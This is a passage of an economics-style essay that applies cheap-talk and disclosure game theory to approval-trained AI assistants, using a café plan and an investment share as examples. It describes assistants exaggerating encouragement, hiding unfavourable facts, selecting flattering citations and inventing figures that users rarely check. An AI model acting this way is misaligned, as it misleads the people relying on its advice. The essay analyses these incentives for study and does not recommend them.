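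Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the user's average loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, which here is 0.013. If she learned nothing, she would invest half her savings, and her average loss would be 1/12, or 0.083.

The most discouraging messages are the most precise. "Almost nothing" places the right share within one percentage point, while "most of it" covers nearly half the range. An assistant that likes to encourage has little reason to send a discouraging message when it is false, so the user can take that message almost literally. But she has to allow for the assistant sending the encouraging message in mediocre cases.

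The assistant doesn't gain from its bias either. A user who interprets messages correctly invests 0.5 on average under any policy, so exaggeration cannot raise her average investment. The assistant's loss is the user's loss plus b², for a total of about 0.015 with four messages and 0.085 with none. Before the assistant learns the state, both would prefer more informative communication.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues compute the number of messages for the first four, and the formulas above give the rest.

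| Bias b | Largest number of messages | Cuts | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Two messages require 4b < 1, so only babbling remains once b reaches 1/4. At exactly 1/4, an assistant that knows the user should invest nothing would like her to invest 0.25. If it tells her the truth, she invests 0, and if it leaves her uninformed, she invests 0.5, so it is indifferent between the two. With a larger bias, it prefers to leave her uninformed even in this worst case.

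In terms of the reward, communication stops at k = 0.5. Moving the user from investing nothing to investing everything then adds 0.5 for encouragement, while the largest possible error subtracts 1. So the advice can convey no information even when the ratings give more weight to accuracy than to encouragement.

Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero. As in the earlier game with two symbols, the receiver has no reason to listen if the messages are noise, and the sender has no reason to send anything but noise if the receiver isn't listening. This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it holds in every cheap-talk game.

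### Approval that depends only on what the user does

As the weight on accuracy shrinks towards zero, the bias grows without limit, and the assistant's reward becomes highest when the user invests as much as possible. The café example has this kind of reward.

If approval u(a) rises with her action a, such an assistant can't influence her, because all messages in use must lead to the same action. Suppose instead that two messages in use led to different actions, a < a′. In any state where the assistant sends the message that leads to a, it could send the other one and earn u(a′), which is more than u(a). It would therefore never send the first message, which contradicts the assumption that both are in use.

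In the café example the user has only two actions, but she might choose at random when she is indifferent, so the same argument shows only that she must go ahead with the same probability after every message the assistant uses. If that probability were above zero, she would have to think the plan at least 50% likely to be sound after every message. But Bayes' rule requires her beliefs after the messages to average to her prior, which is 30%. She therefore never goes ahead. Approval is 0, and she is right 70% of the time, as she would be without an assistant.

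The user and the assistant would both have done better under full revelation, where approval averages 0.3. Full revelation is not an equilibrium, because if the user believed the assistant, it would get more approval by praising unsound plans too. When the prior probability that a plan is sound is 0.7, uninformative messages don't reduce the assistant's approval, which is 1 because the user goes ahead whatever it writes, but she is still right only 70% of the time.

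Her beliefs could still move a little in this example. One message might leave her at 0.1 and another at 0.4, because she would not go ahead in either case. But if the assistant serves users with many different thresholds and does not know the threshold of the user it is addressing, a higher belief always raises the chance that the user goes ahead, so every message in use must leave the same belief.

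### Approval for confident answers in either direction

The proof relied on approval rising with the user's action. A weaker result holds without that assumption. If approval does not depend on the state, all messages the assistant uses must earn the same approval. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out what this condition allows.

Let v(p) be the highest approval the assistant can get when the user believes with probability p that the plan is sound. Suppose her rating reflects only how certain she feels after the answer, so that v(p) = |2p − 1|. At her prior of 0.3, she gives a rating of 0.4. If the assistant reveals the truth, she becomes certain and gives 1, whether or not the plan is sound. Both messages earn the same rating, so the assistant has no reason to lie, and full revelation is an equilibrium even though her rating doesn't depend on whether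 the answer was right.

People probably enjoy confident good news more than confident bad news. Suppose that certainty that the plan is sound still earns 1, but that ratings for beliefs below 0.5 are only 0.6 times as high, so that certainty that it is unsound earns 0.6. Full revelation then fails, because praise would earn more than criticism. The assistant can restore the balance by making praise less reliable. If it praises every sound plan and about 11% of unsound ones, the user's belief after praise is

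0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107) ≈ 0.8

and her rating is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, the same as for criticism. If she goes ahead when the assistant praises the plan, she is right 92.5% of the time. Even if certainty of bad news earned only 0.2, an equilibrium of this kind would leave her belief after praise at 0.6 and make her right 80% of the time.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that this construction works generally. Suppose the assistant could use a policy under which it earns at least s from every message, and s is at least what it earns by saying nothing. Then there is an equilibrium in which it earns exactly s, because messages that earn more can be diluted until they earn s. Messages that earn too little can't be improved in a comparable way, so the worst message the assistant has to send limits what it can earn in its best equilibrium.

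This gives a way to read the answer off a graph of v. A *quasiconcave* curve has no valleys: once it begins to fall, it never rises again. The *quasiconcave envelope* of v is the lowest such curve that is nowhere below v, and Lipnowski and Ravid prove that its height at the prior is the most the assistant can earn in equilibrium. With two states, one finds it by taking the highest approval available at any belief up to the prior, then the highest at any belief from the prior upwards, and keeping the smaller of the two. (An assistant that could commit to a policy would use the higher, concave envelope instead.)

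For the uneven confidence ratings, those two maxima are 0.6 and 1, so the best value is 0.6. In the original café example, v is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for the rest. At the prior of 0.3, the maxima are therefore 0 and 1, the best value is 0, and talk cannot help. Talk helps only if some belief on each side of the prior would bring more approval than the prior does.

Diluting praise is wasteful. With ratings of 0.6 and 1, a user who could trust the assistant completely would always be right, and the assistant's average approval would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 instead of 0.6. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) concludes more generally that, under its assumptions and apart from coincidences in the payoffs, a sender whose approval does not depend on the state cannot influence the receiver's action through cheap talk without leaving gains unused.

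Lipnowski and Ravid's leading example illustrates dilution when the adviser has a favourite. A think tank knows which of two reforms is good. Its payoff is 2 if a lawmaker passes the second, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. The lawmaker initially thinks each reform is equally likely to be the good one, and he will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. In the think tank's best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is not. The lawmaker always follows a recommendation of the first reform. A recommendation of the second leaves him exactly 75% sure, and he follows it half the time, so both recommendations give the think tank an average payoff of 1.

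Another of their examples resembles the case of a user who rates replies by how much they change her plans. A broker knows how much of an asset an investor should hold, and earns a fee on each unit she buys or sells. Suppose the right holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she now holds 0.5, and the fee is 0.05 per unit. In the equilibrium that is best for both of them, the broker reveals only whether she should hold more or less than 0.5. Allowing for the fee, she moves to 0.7 or 0.3, and the broker earns 0.01 either way. The broker can't credibly add "much more" or "slightly less", because he would always send whichever message led to the larger trade. A user who rewards any substantial change of plan could therefore learn which way to move, but not how far.

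### Comparing several things at once

A user often asks about several things together, such as two business ideas or the strengths and weaknesses of one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a sender with state-independent preferences can always say something credible if the state has at least two continuous dimensions and the receiver acts on her estimate of each. For example, an adviser who wants to exaggerate the merits of both business ideas can still be believed about which is better.

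In their simplest example, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy one, no matter which. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows what the goods are worth to her. If he says nothing, she expects 0.5 from either good and buys with probability 1/2. If he names the better good, she expects 2/3 from it and buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to name the worse one, since either recommendation gives him the same chance of a sale. The buyer's expected value, including the option of not buying, also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.72.

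A version of the café example works the same way. Suppose the user has two independent plans, each sound with probability 0.3, and approves if she ends up with a plan to pursue. The assistant names the better plan, choosing at random if they are equally good. The named plan is unsound only if both are, which has probability 0.49, so she assigns probability 0.51 to its being sound and goes ahead. The probability of approval rises to 1, from 0 when she asked about only one plan and the assistant could not influence her.

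This outcome is better for the assistant than for her. Nearly half the time neither plan is sound, and the assistant recommends one anyway. Her belief is only just above her threshold, so she gains very little from the advice. With three such plans, the recommended one would be sound with probability 0.66, and she would gain more. But the assistant would never tell her that all the plans were bad, so this kind of comparative advice helps her choose among them but not decide whether to choose any.

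Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof covers approval that favours one question over another. With two questions, each state is a point in a square. A line through an interior point divides the square, and the assistant reports only which side the state is on. If one report earns more approval than the other, turning the line gradually through half a circle about that point swaps the two sides, so the report that earned more now earns less. At some angle in between, the two reports must earn the same approval, and the assistant then has no reason to lie.

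Suppose, for instance, that a user asks for a review of her plan's concept and its finances. Each is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, and her overall rating is four times her estimate of the concept plus her estimate of the finances. If the dividing line passes through the centre of the square, the two credible reports leave her with these estimates:

| Report | Concept | Finances | Rating |
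|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is the relative strength | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| The finances are the relative strength | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

Praise for the concept, which the assistant has the strongest incentive to give, raises the user's estimate of it by only 0.06 and lowers her estimate of the finances by 0.24. Either report leaves her overall rating unchanged. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that when the rating is linear, as it is here, a series of finer comparisons can reveal almost everything except the weighted total. The user learns nothing about that total, which the assistant has an incentive to inflate.

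The result also depends on her rating the review as a whole. If she asked about the concept and the finances in separate conversations, and each rating rose with her estimate of the one she had asked about, each conversation would be a one-dimensional case and the assistant could tell her nothing about either.

Some users would give the assistant a reason to avoid comparisons. When a user learns which of two equally promising parts of a plan is better, her estimates move from 0.5 each to 2/3 and 1/3. Her rating rises from 0.5 to 2/3 if it follows the best part of the plan, but falls to 1/3 if it follows the weakest. The comparison is an equilibrium in both cases, but in the second the assistant would have done better by babbling. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove more generally that influential talk benefits a sender whose payoff is quasiconvex in the receiver's estimates (as with the best part)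 and hurts one whose payoff is quasiconcave (as with the weakest).

### How fragile the exceptions are

In all these exceptions, the assistant is informative only because it is indifferent. It gets the same reward for a false report as for a true one, so it has no incentive to report the truth. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) states that when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, no behaviour by the receiver can make an informative policy strictly better for the sender than an uninformative one. Wolitzky raises a related worry. If the assistant had small private preferences among messages, one would expect those preferences to determine what it says, since it does not care about the state.

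A small change in the reward can either preserve the informative equilibrium or eliminate it. Suppose other parts of training give the assistant a slight preference for the user to be right. In the example with uneven confidence ratings, it would then strictly prefer to praise sound plans, and a small adjustment to how often it praises unsound ones would preserve the equilibrium. If it slightly preferred her to be wrong, its incentive to praise would be stronger for unsound plans than for sound ones, and only the babbling equilibrium would remain.

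*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) studies whether equilibria in games with two states survive small changes in the sender's preferences. Only the payoffs from babbling survive every sufficiently small change. But the sender's best payoff always meets a weaker standard, which requires only that ranges of preferences arbitrarily close to the original, rather than isolated cases, support nearly the same outcome. This is somewhat reassuring about an assistant whose training also rewards accuracy a little, because that reward shifts its preferences in the helpful direction.

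*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that some equilibria collapse when the receiver has even a little private information. As Steg and colleagues summarise the result, the sender's best equilibrium survives if it is uninformative or if it sometimes reveals a state completely. The confidence example meets the second condition, because criticism proves that the plan is unsound. They also report Diehl and Kuzmics's (2021) finding that no informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's games survives if the receiver is slightly uncertain about what the sender wants.

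Chakraborty and Harbaugh are more optimistic. They show, for example, that if the sender very probably has the expected preferences, then under mild conditions there is an equilibrium in which a sender with those preferences still informs the receiver, while the unlikely types always make the same recommendation. They also show that with finitely many possible sender types, an influential equilibrium exists as long as the questions outnumber the types. The disagreement is about which kind of uncertainty is realistic. Users can only guess at a trained assistant's exact reward, so a continuous range of possible leanings seems more plausible than a short list.

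### Which equilibrium to expect

Even where informative equilibria are robust, the theory does not say that the assistant and the user will reach one. With a bias of 0.04, the investment game has four equilibria:

| Messages | Cuts | User's average loss | Investment after the lowest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.022 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.087 |
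| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.005 |

Moving from one message to two removes most of the loss, while adding a fourth reduces it hardly at all. The parties would therefore lose little by missing the best equilibrium, as long as they avoided babbling.

Economists usually assume the parties play the most informative equilibrium, partly because both prefer it before the state is known. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this argument unconvincing because an assistant that already knows the state may prefer another equilibrium. For example, if the right share is 0.46, the assistant wants the user to invest 0.5, which is what she does under babbling.

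Game theorists also use other methods, called *refinements*, to discard implausible equilibria. Most restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain that these refinements do not rule out any equilibrium outcome in cheap talk, because messages are costless and every such outcome can be produced by an equilibrium that uses all the messages.

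Farrell's *neologism-proofness*, a refinement designed for cheap talk, is too strict. It lets the sender invent a new message such as "the state is in this set". An equilibrium fails if, for some such set, the sender would gain from being believed in every state in the set and in no state outside it. In the four-message equilibrium above, an assistant that knows θ is above about 0.78 would gain from saying so and being believed, since the user would then invest 0.89 instead of 0.755. In lower states it would not want to make the claim. The most informative equilibrium therefore fails, and Chen and colleagues note that in this uniform example every equilibrium fails whenever there is more than one.

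Their own condition, *no incentive to separate*, concerns only the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if the assistant, knowing that the user should invest nothing, does at least as well as it would by proving this to her. If it proved this, she would invest 0, which is 0.04 away from what the assistant wants. Under the first three equilibria in the table, her investment is 0.46, 0.17 and 0.047 away, so the assistant would rather prove the bad news. Under the fourth, the most informative, it is 0.035 away, so only that equilibrium passes.

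Chen and colleagues derive the condition from small departures from pure cheap talk. One is a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always believes it, and another is a small penalty for lying. Both seem plausible for AI assistants, because some of their training rewards honesty and some of their users take them literally. But the derivations also assume that higher states lead to higher messages, and Chen and colleagues show that the result can fail without some such restriction. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) likewise select a single informative equilibrium by ruling out dominated strategies, but only for players whose strategies are monotonic.

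These arguments rule out far fewer equilibria when approval doesn't depend on the state. If approval rises with the user's action, proving that the state is the lowest would bring the worst possible response, so even babbling satisfies the no-incentive condition. Steg and colleagues point out that neologism-proofness also has almost no effect, because the assistant has the same preferences in every state and no new message could benefit it in only some of them. At most, the test removes equilibria in which the assistant gets less approval than it would by babbling.

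Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, instead compares whole equilibria. One equilibrium defeats another if the sender types that prefer it would switch to it, and this would lead the other types to switch too. This criterion can select among equilibria in some cheap-talk games, but it can also produce cycles, with no equilibrium that defeats all the others. A good equilibrium may also be hard to find. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* proves that in games with many states and many actions, even deciding whether any equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than babbling is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. With only two actions, as in the café example, finding the sender's best equilibrium is easy.

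A user who consults the same assistant repeatedly can also influence which equilibrium they play by threatening to ignore it for good once she catches it lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies such threats in a game where the receiver learns the truth after every round. The threat can support complete honesty in principle, but carrying it out would hurt both sides, so after a lie they would both rather start talking again. If they can renegotiate in this way, the receiver cannot get close to her best outcome.

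The receiver has to offer the sender something in return for honesty. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's version of the prosecutor's game, the sender tells the truth, and the receiver sometimes takes the action the sender wants even when the sender's report counts against it. The café user would have to go ahead with some plans that the assistant had honestly called unsound. She would also need to learn the truth about the plans she dropped, which is hard because a café that never opens provides little evidence of whether it would have failed.

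## Checkable facts: when everything is revealed and when facts are selected

The results so far assume that the assistant could have written the same words about any plan. Under verifiable disclosure, it can omit facts but not misstate them. Two economists showed in 1981 that omitting facts may gain it nothing, even if the approval it receives depends only on what the user does.

### How silence unravels

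*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many. He can say anything true about the number, or say nothing. If he says that a box holds at least six, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and earned more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

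The investment game works the same way. Suppose the right share of the user's savings to invest is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, all equally likely, and approval rises with the amount she invests. Under cheap talk, the assistant could not credibly tell her anything about the share. Now suppose it can either prove the true share or stay silent. If it always stayed silent, she would invest the average, 50%. But an assistant that knows the share is 100% would do better to prove it, and once it does, silence implies a lower average.

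| Shares the assistant proves | Her investment after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 75% and above | 25% |
| 50% and above | 12.5% |
| 25% and above | 0% |

In every row but the last, the highest share still hidden is more than she invests after silence, so an assistant that knows it has that share will prove it too. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it stops only when silence implies the lowest possible share.

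Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. His report can be as vague as he likes but not false. Since he could always show the buyer everything, he will never make a report that leaves her estimate of the product lower than the full data would. But by Bayes' rule, her estimates after his reports have the same average as her estimates from the full data. If none is lower and the averages are equal, none can be higher, so she buys what she would have bought after seeing everything.

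Milgrom also considers a buyer who ignores every report, which leaves the salesman no reason to make an informative one. He rejects this outcome because the buyer would be acting against her own interest by ignoring proof. His objection does not rule out the same outcome in cheap talk, where it is called babbling, because reports there prove nothing.

In the café example, the assistant proves that a plan is sound whenever it is, so silence lowers the user's belief that the plan is sound to zero. She is always right about the plan, and average approval is 0.3. Approval was zero under cheap talk, so the assistant also gains from being unable to lie.

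Unravelling requires a sender that gains from each improvement in the receiver's belief. If the prior were 0.7, the user would go ahead without advice, so an assistant with a sound plan would have no reason to prove it. Always staying silent would then be an equilibrium with approval of 1. That equilibrium breaks down if the assistant gains even slightly from making the user surer, as an assistant serving users with different thresholds would. The rest of this section assumes such a gain.

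Four further conditions matter:

1. The user knows that the assistant has the relevant facts.
2. The assistant can prove them, and proving them costs it nothing.
3. She knows in which direction it wants to move her belief.
4. She reads silence sceptically.

If any of these fails, some bad news can stay hidden, though how much varies a great deal.

### When the assistant may have no evidence

An assistant might say nothing about the café's finances because they are bad or because it found no figures. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would not harm the firm if released. In one, managers can withhold information because shareholders cannot tell whether they are hiding something or have nothing to report.

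Suppose the assistant has proof of the plan's quality with probability 0.8, whether the plan is sound or not. It shows proof that a plan is sound and hides proof that a plan is unsound. Silence then comes from every unsound plan and from the sound plans it can't document, so the user's belief after silence is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08

She stays put and is wrong only about the 6% of plans that are sound but undocumented, so she is right 94% of the time. Approval is 0.24. The people who lose most are those with good plans for which the assistant has no evidence.

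Hiding bad news does the assistant no good in that case, because she stays put anyway. With a prior of 0.6 and proof available only 20% of the time, her belief after silence is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.55

so she goes ahead. The assistant gets approval for every plan, and she is right 60% of the time, no more often than without it. If it had proof 80% of the time, silence would leave her at 0.23 and she would stay put. With this prior, the change comes when proof is available a third of the time.

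With a continuous state, even a little doubt stops the unravelling before it reaches the bottom. Let the right share be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that the assistant can prove it. It proves every share above some cut-off s and stays silent below it. At the cut-off it must be indifferent, so s is also what the user invests after silence:

s = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × s × s/2] / [(1 − q) + q × s]

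The numerator combines the average share when the assistant has no proof with the average when it has proof and hides it. The solution is

s = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

At q = 0.8, the assistant hides every share below 31%. Even at q = 0.99, when the doubt is one in a hundred, it hides every share below 9%, where a warning would be most useful.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) finds, in a more general model, that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. The sender either discloses only when the state falls within a single range or conceals only when it falls within one, depending on how the sender's and receiver's preferred actions vary with the state.

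An assistant can write that it found no reliable figures, but it usually can't prove that. The statement is therefore cheap talk, and an assistant with bad figures would also gain by making it.

### When proof is costly or the assistant's leaning is unclear

The assistant can lose approval by proving its case if raters find quotations and tables tedious. Suppose approval equals the share the user invests, minus c if the assistant offers proof. If it is silent about every share below a cut-off t, she invests t/2 after silence. At the cut-off, proof and silence earn equal approval, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c. The assistant hides every share below 20% when c is 0.1, and every share when c is 0.5. Unlike the user who wonders whether the assistant has any evidence, she knows after silence that the news is fairly bad, but not how bad.

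Grossman considers the extreme case in which proof costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, so buyers can't tell sellers apart by what they disclose. A seller can offer a warranty instead, as long as both sides can later observe something related to quality, such as whether a car breaks down. Grossman shows that rational, risk-averse buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. One of his examples is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An assistant rated before the café opens offers nothing like a warranty, because its ratings can't depend on how the café does.

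The sceptical reading of silence also depends on knowing what the assistant wants. Suppose half of all assistants want the user to go ahead and half want her to drop the plan, perhaps because their training penalised risky encouragement. She can't tell which kind she is using. Encouraging assistants prove that sound plans are sound and keep quiet about the others, while cautious ones do the reverse. After silence, the chance that the plan is sound is

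(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

She therefore keeps her prior belief when the assistant is silent, so she stays put and misses the sound plans that cautious assistants concealed. Overall, she is right 85% of the time.

An assistant rewarded for agreement favours the opinion each user has expressed, so a user can tell which way its reply to her is likely to be slanted. If she has said that she thinks a plan is good, she should take missing evidence as a sign that it is bad, and the reverse if she has said that it is bad. Most people don't read replies this way. When a reply as a whole agrees with them, they don't count a lack of support for their view as an argument against it.

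### When there is room for only some of the facts

Even a fully informed assistant that can prove every fact without effort can't fit everything it has read into one answer. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of a salesman's N observations. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that each one he left out is no better than the worst one he reported.

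How much she learns depends heavily on k. Suppose five facts, such as the rent, the lease and the number of passers-by, bear on the café plan. Each is favourable with probability 0.8 if the plan is sound and 0.2 if it is unsound, independently of the others. The prior is 0.3. The table compares an assistant that chooses which facts to show with one that must report on the facts the user names in advance.

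| Facts shown, out of five | Belief if the assistant chooses and all are favourable | User right if the assistant chooses | User right if she names the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 94% | 90% |

A single favourable fact that the assistant chooses doesn't help her here, because two thirds of unsound plans have at least one. If she asks specifically about the lease, a favourable answer raises her belief that the plan is sound to 0.63, and she goes ahead.

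If the assistant can show only three of the five facts, she does better to let it choose which. If it can produce three favourable facts, most of the five are favourable, and she would make the same decision after seeing them all. If she chooses the three herself, the two she doesn't see would sometimes have changed her mind.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study how much choice to give a sender who can disclose only some of his information. They find that rules limiting his choice make disclosure more informative under certain circumstances, and the example suggests that a tight limit on space is one of them. The example assumes that the user treats all favourable facts alike. If both sides expected the assistant to mention a good lease first, she would think less of the plan when the assistant led with something else, and she would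 learn about the lease without having to ask.

This kind of selection comes naturally in sales pitches. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of the projected lifetime cost of one particular model. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose what to put on it.

An assistant that remembers its users can choose facts to suit each of them. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms and political campaigners who use personal information this way. They show that both senders and receivers can benefit, depending partly on whether receivers are wary of senders collecting data about them. If an assistant knows that a user cares mainly about whether she can get out of the lease early, it can use its limited space to describe the break clause. It could also use what it knows to pick the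 fact that would impress her most.

### When users read too little into silence

Grossman stresses that his buyers need no experience of the seller. They work out what silence means by considering who would profit from it. This is a lot to expect of an ordinary person. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this reasoning with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. They also asked both senders and receivers about their beliefs, which helps to separate a failure to reason correctly from a failure to act on correct reasoning.

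Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was only partial. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have withheld information because they correctly judged that it would work.

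A small extension of the investment game shows how credulous users affect everyone else. Suppose a share n of users treat silence as no news and invest 50%, while the rest read it correctly. The assistant always has free proof but can't tell the two groups apart. If it hides every share below t, sceptical users invest t/2 after silence. At the cut-off, proving the truth must bring the same average investment as silence:

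t = n × ½ + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n / (1 + n)

If half of users are credulous, the assistant hides the right share of savings to invest whenever it is below a third. Credulous users then invest 50%, although the right share averages 17% in these cases. Sceptical users invest 17%, which is right on average, but they no longer learn whether the right share is 2% or 30%. The assistant would have revealed it if no users were credulous.

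Credulity, or treating the assistant's silence as no news, is harmless for a user who would drop her plan without advice. If her prior that the plan is sound is 0.3, she drops every plan the assistant doesn't prove sound, and she is always right. If her prior is 0.6, she goes ahead after silence and is right only 60% of the time. People who bring a plan to an assistant are often already inclined to go ahead with it, so they are probably closer to the second case.

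In ordinary use, people rarely get the feedback that Jin and colleagues found important. A user who reads a one-sided summary of a lease rarely finds out what it left out, and if she does, it may be years later, when the landlord invokes the omitted clause. Raters who see only the reply can't tell an answer that omits a bad clause from one about a lease that has no bad clauses, so a reward model fitted to their ratings will not penalise the omission. Training could then produce selective replies even though no rater likes selectiveness.

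### Assistants that cite their sources

Many assistants now search the web or a set of documents and cite what they used. This brings them closer to the disclosure model, but only for claims specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. Similarly, a link to the lease lets the user check a claim that the landlord can raise the rent every year, but it helps much less with a claim that the terms are "broadly favourable".

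Someone also has to check the facts. Suppose the user believes a cited figure unless she opens the source, and she opens one source in ten. If the plan is unsound, the assistant gets no approval for telling the truth, but an invented figure gets approval of 1 nine times out of ten. To deter invention, she or the developer would have to subtract at least 9 each time she catches it, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Just withholding approval would not be enough. Automated citation checks could help by making verification easy enough to do every time.

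Even when every citation is accurate, the assistant can still select which facts to cite. Each of the earlier facts is favourable with probability 0.8 if the plan is sound and 0.2 if it is unsound. Suppose the assistant cites three favourable documents, but the number it had to choose from varies.

| Documents available | Chance that an unsound plan yields three favourable ones | Belief after three favourable citations |
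|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.30 |

The same three citations are strong evidence if the assistant chose them from five documents, but almost no evidence if it chose them from fifty. A user who assumed five when there were fifty would be 87% sure that a plan was sound when the actual chance was 30%. A better search tool can therefore make an assistant's favourable citations less informative, because the assistant has more documents to choose from.

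Milgrom states that his full-disclosure result requires the seller's statements to be true and the buyer to be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." An assistant's list of citations does not let the user verify that claim. A complete record of what the assistant searched for and opened would come closer, if it were produced independently of the assistant and if the user, or a program acting for her, went through it.

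Users are in a stronger position when they supply the document themselves. If a user uploads her lease and asks whether she can leave early, she knows the assistant has the answer and she has named the fact she wants, so a vague reply should worry her. If she instead asks the assistant to find out whether a plan is any good, she knows much less about what it found, and it has far more freedom over what to mention.

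Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require sellers to disclose particular facts. If unravelling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough. Efforts to stop assistants from inventing facts resemble such a law, and they still let assistants select which true facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a chatbot that could state only true facts still led some users to false beliefs. A duty to disclose is harder to put into practice, because someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. That is feasible for a lease, where a checklist could cover the rent, the break clause and who pays for repairs, but much harder for an open question such as whether to put one's savings into a café.

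## What an assistant would reveal under a policy known in advance

A company could decide how often its assistant praises each kind of plan, publish that policy and keep to it, instead of requiring the assistant to disclose particular facts. It is doubtful that users could rely on such a policy in practice. If they could, the policy that earned the most approval in the café example would give the user some information but leave her no better off.

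### The policy that earns the most approval

Under a known policy, as in any equilibrium, the user's beliefs after the messages must average to 0.3, her prior that a plan is sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so the assistant can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average by choosing a suitable policy. To leave her at belief p with a message whose overall probability is τ, the assistant sends that message for a share pτ/0.3 of sound plans and (1 − p)τ/0.7 of unsound ones.

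The assistant can therefore choose beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards. On the graph of v(p), its approval at each belief p, it can reach any point on the straight line between two points by mixing the two beliefs. The most it can earn is the height, at the prior, of the *concave envelope* of v, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below v. (Cheap talk allows only level lines, which is why it leads to the lower, quasiconcave envelope.)

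In the café example, v jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, so the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The line joins the beliefs 0 and 0.5, so the best policy leaves the user with one of those two beliefs, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. By the formula above, the assistant says "go ahead" for every sound plan and for 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 of unsound ones. The user goes ahead with 60% of plans, although she knows only 30% are sound.

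She decides correctly on the 30% of plans that are sound and the 40% that the assistant tells her to drop. That is 70% in total, the same as if she had no advice and dropped every plan. "Drop it" is always correct but doesn't change her decision. "Go ahead" changes her decision, but it leaves her exactly 50% sure that the plan is sound, and at those odds going ahead is no better for her than dropping it. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in an example where a firm designs a product trial. Customers who buy after the trial are only just willing to, so the firm gets all the benefit of the information.

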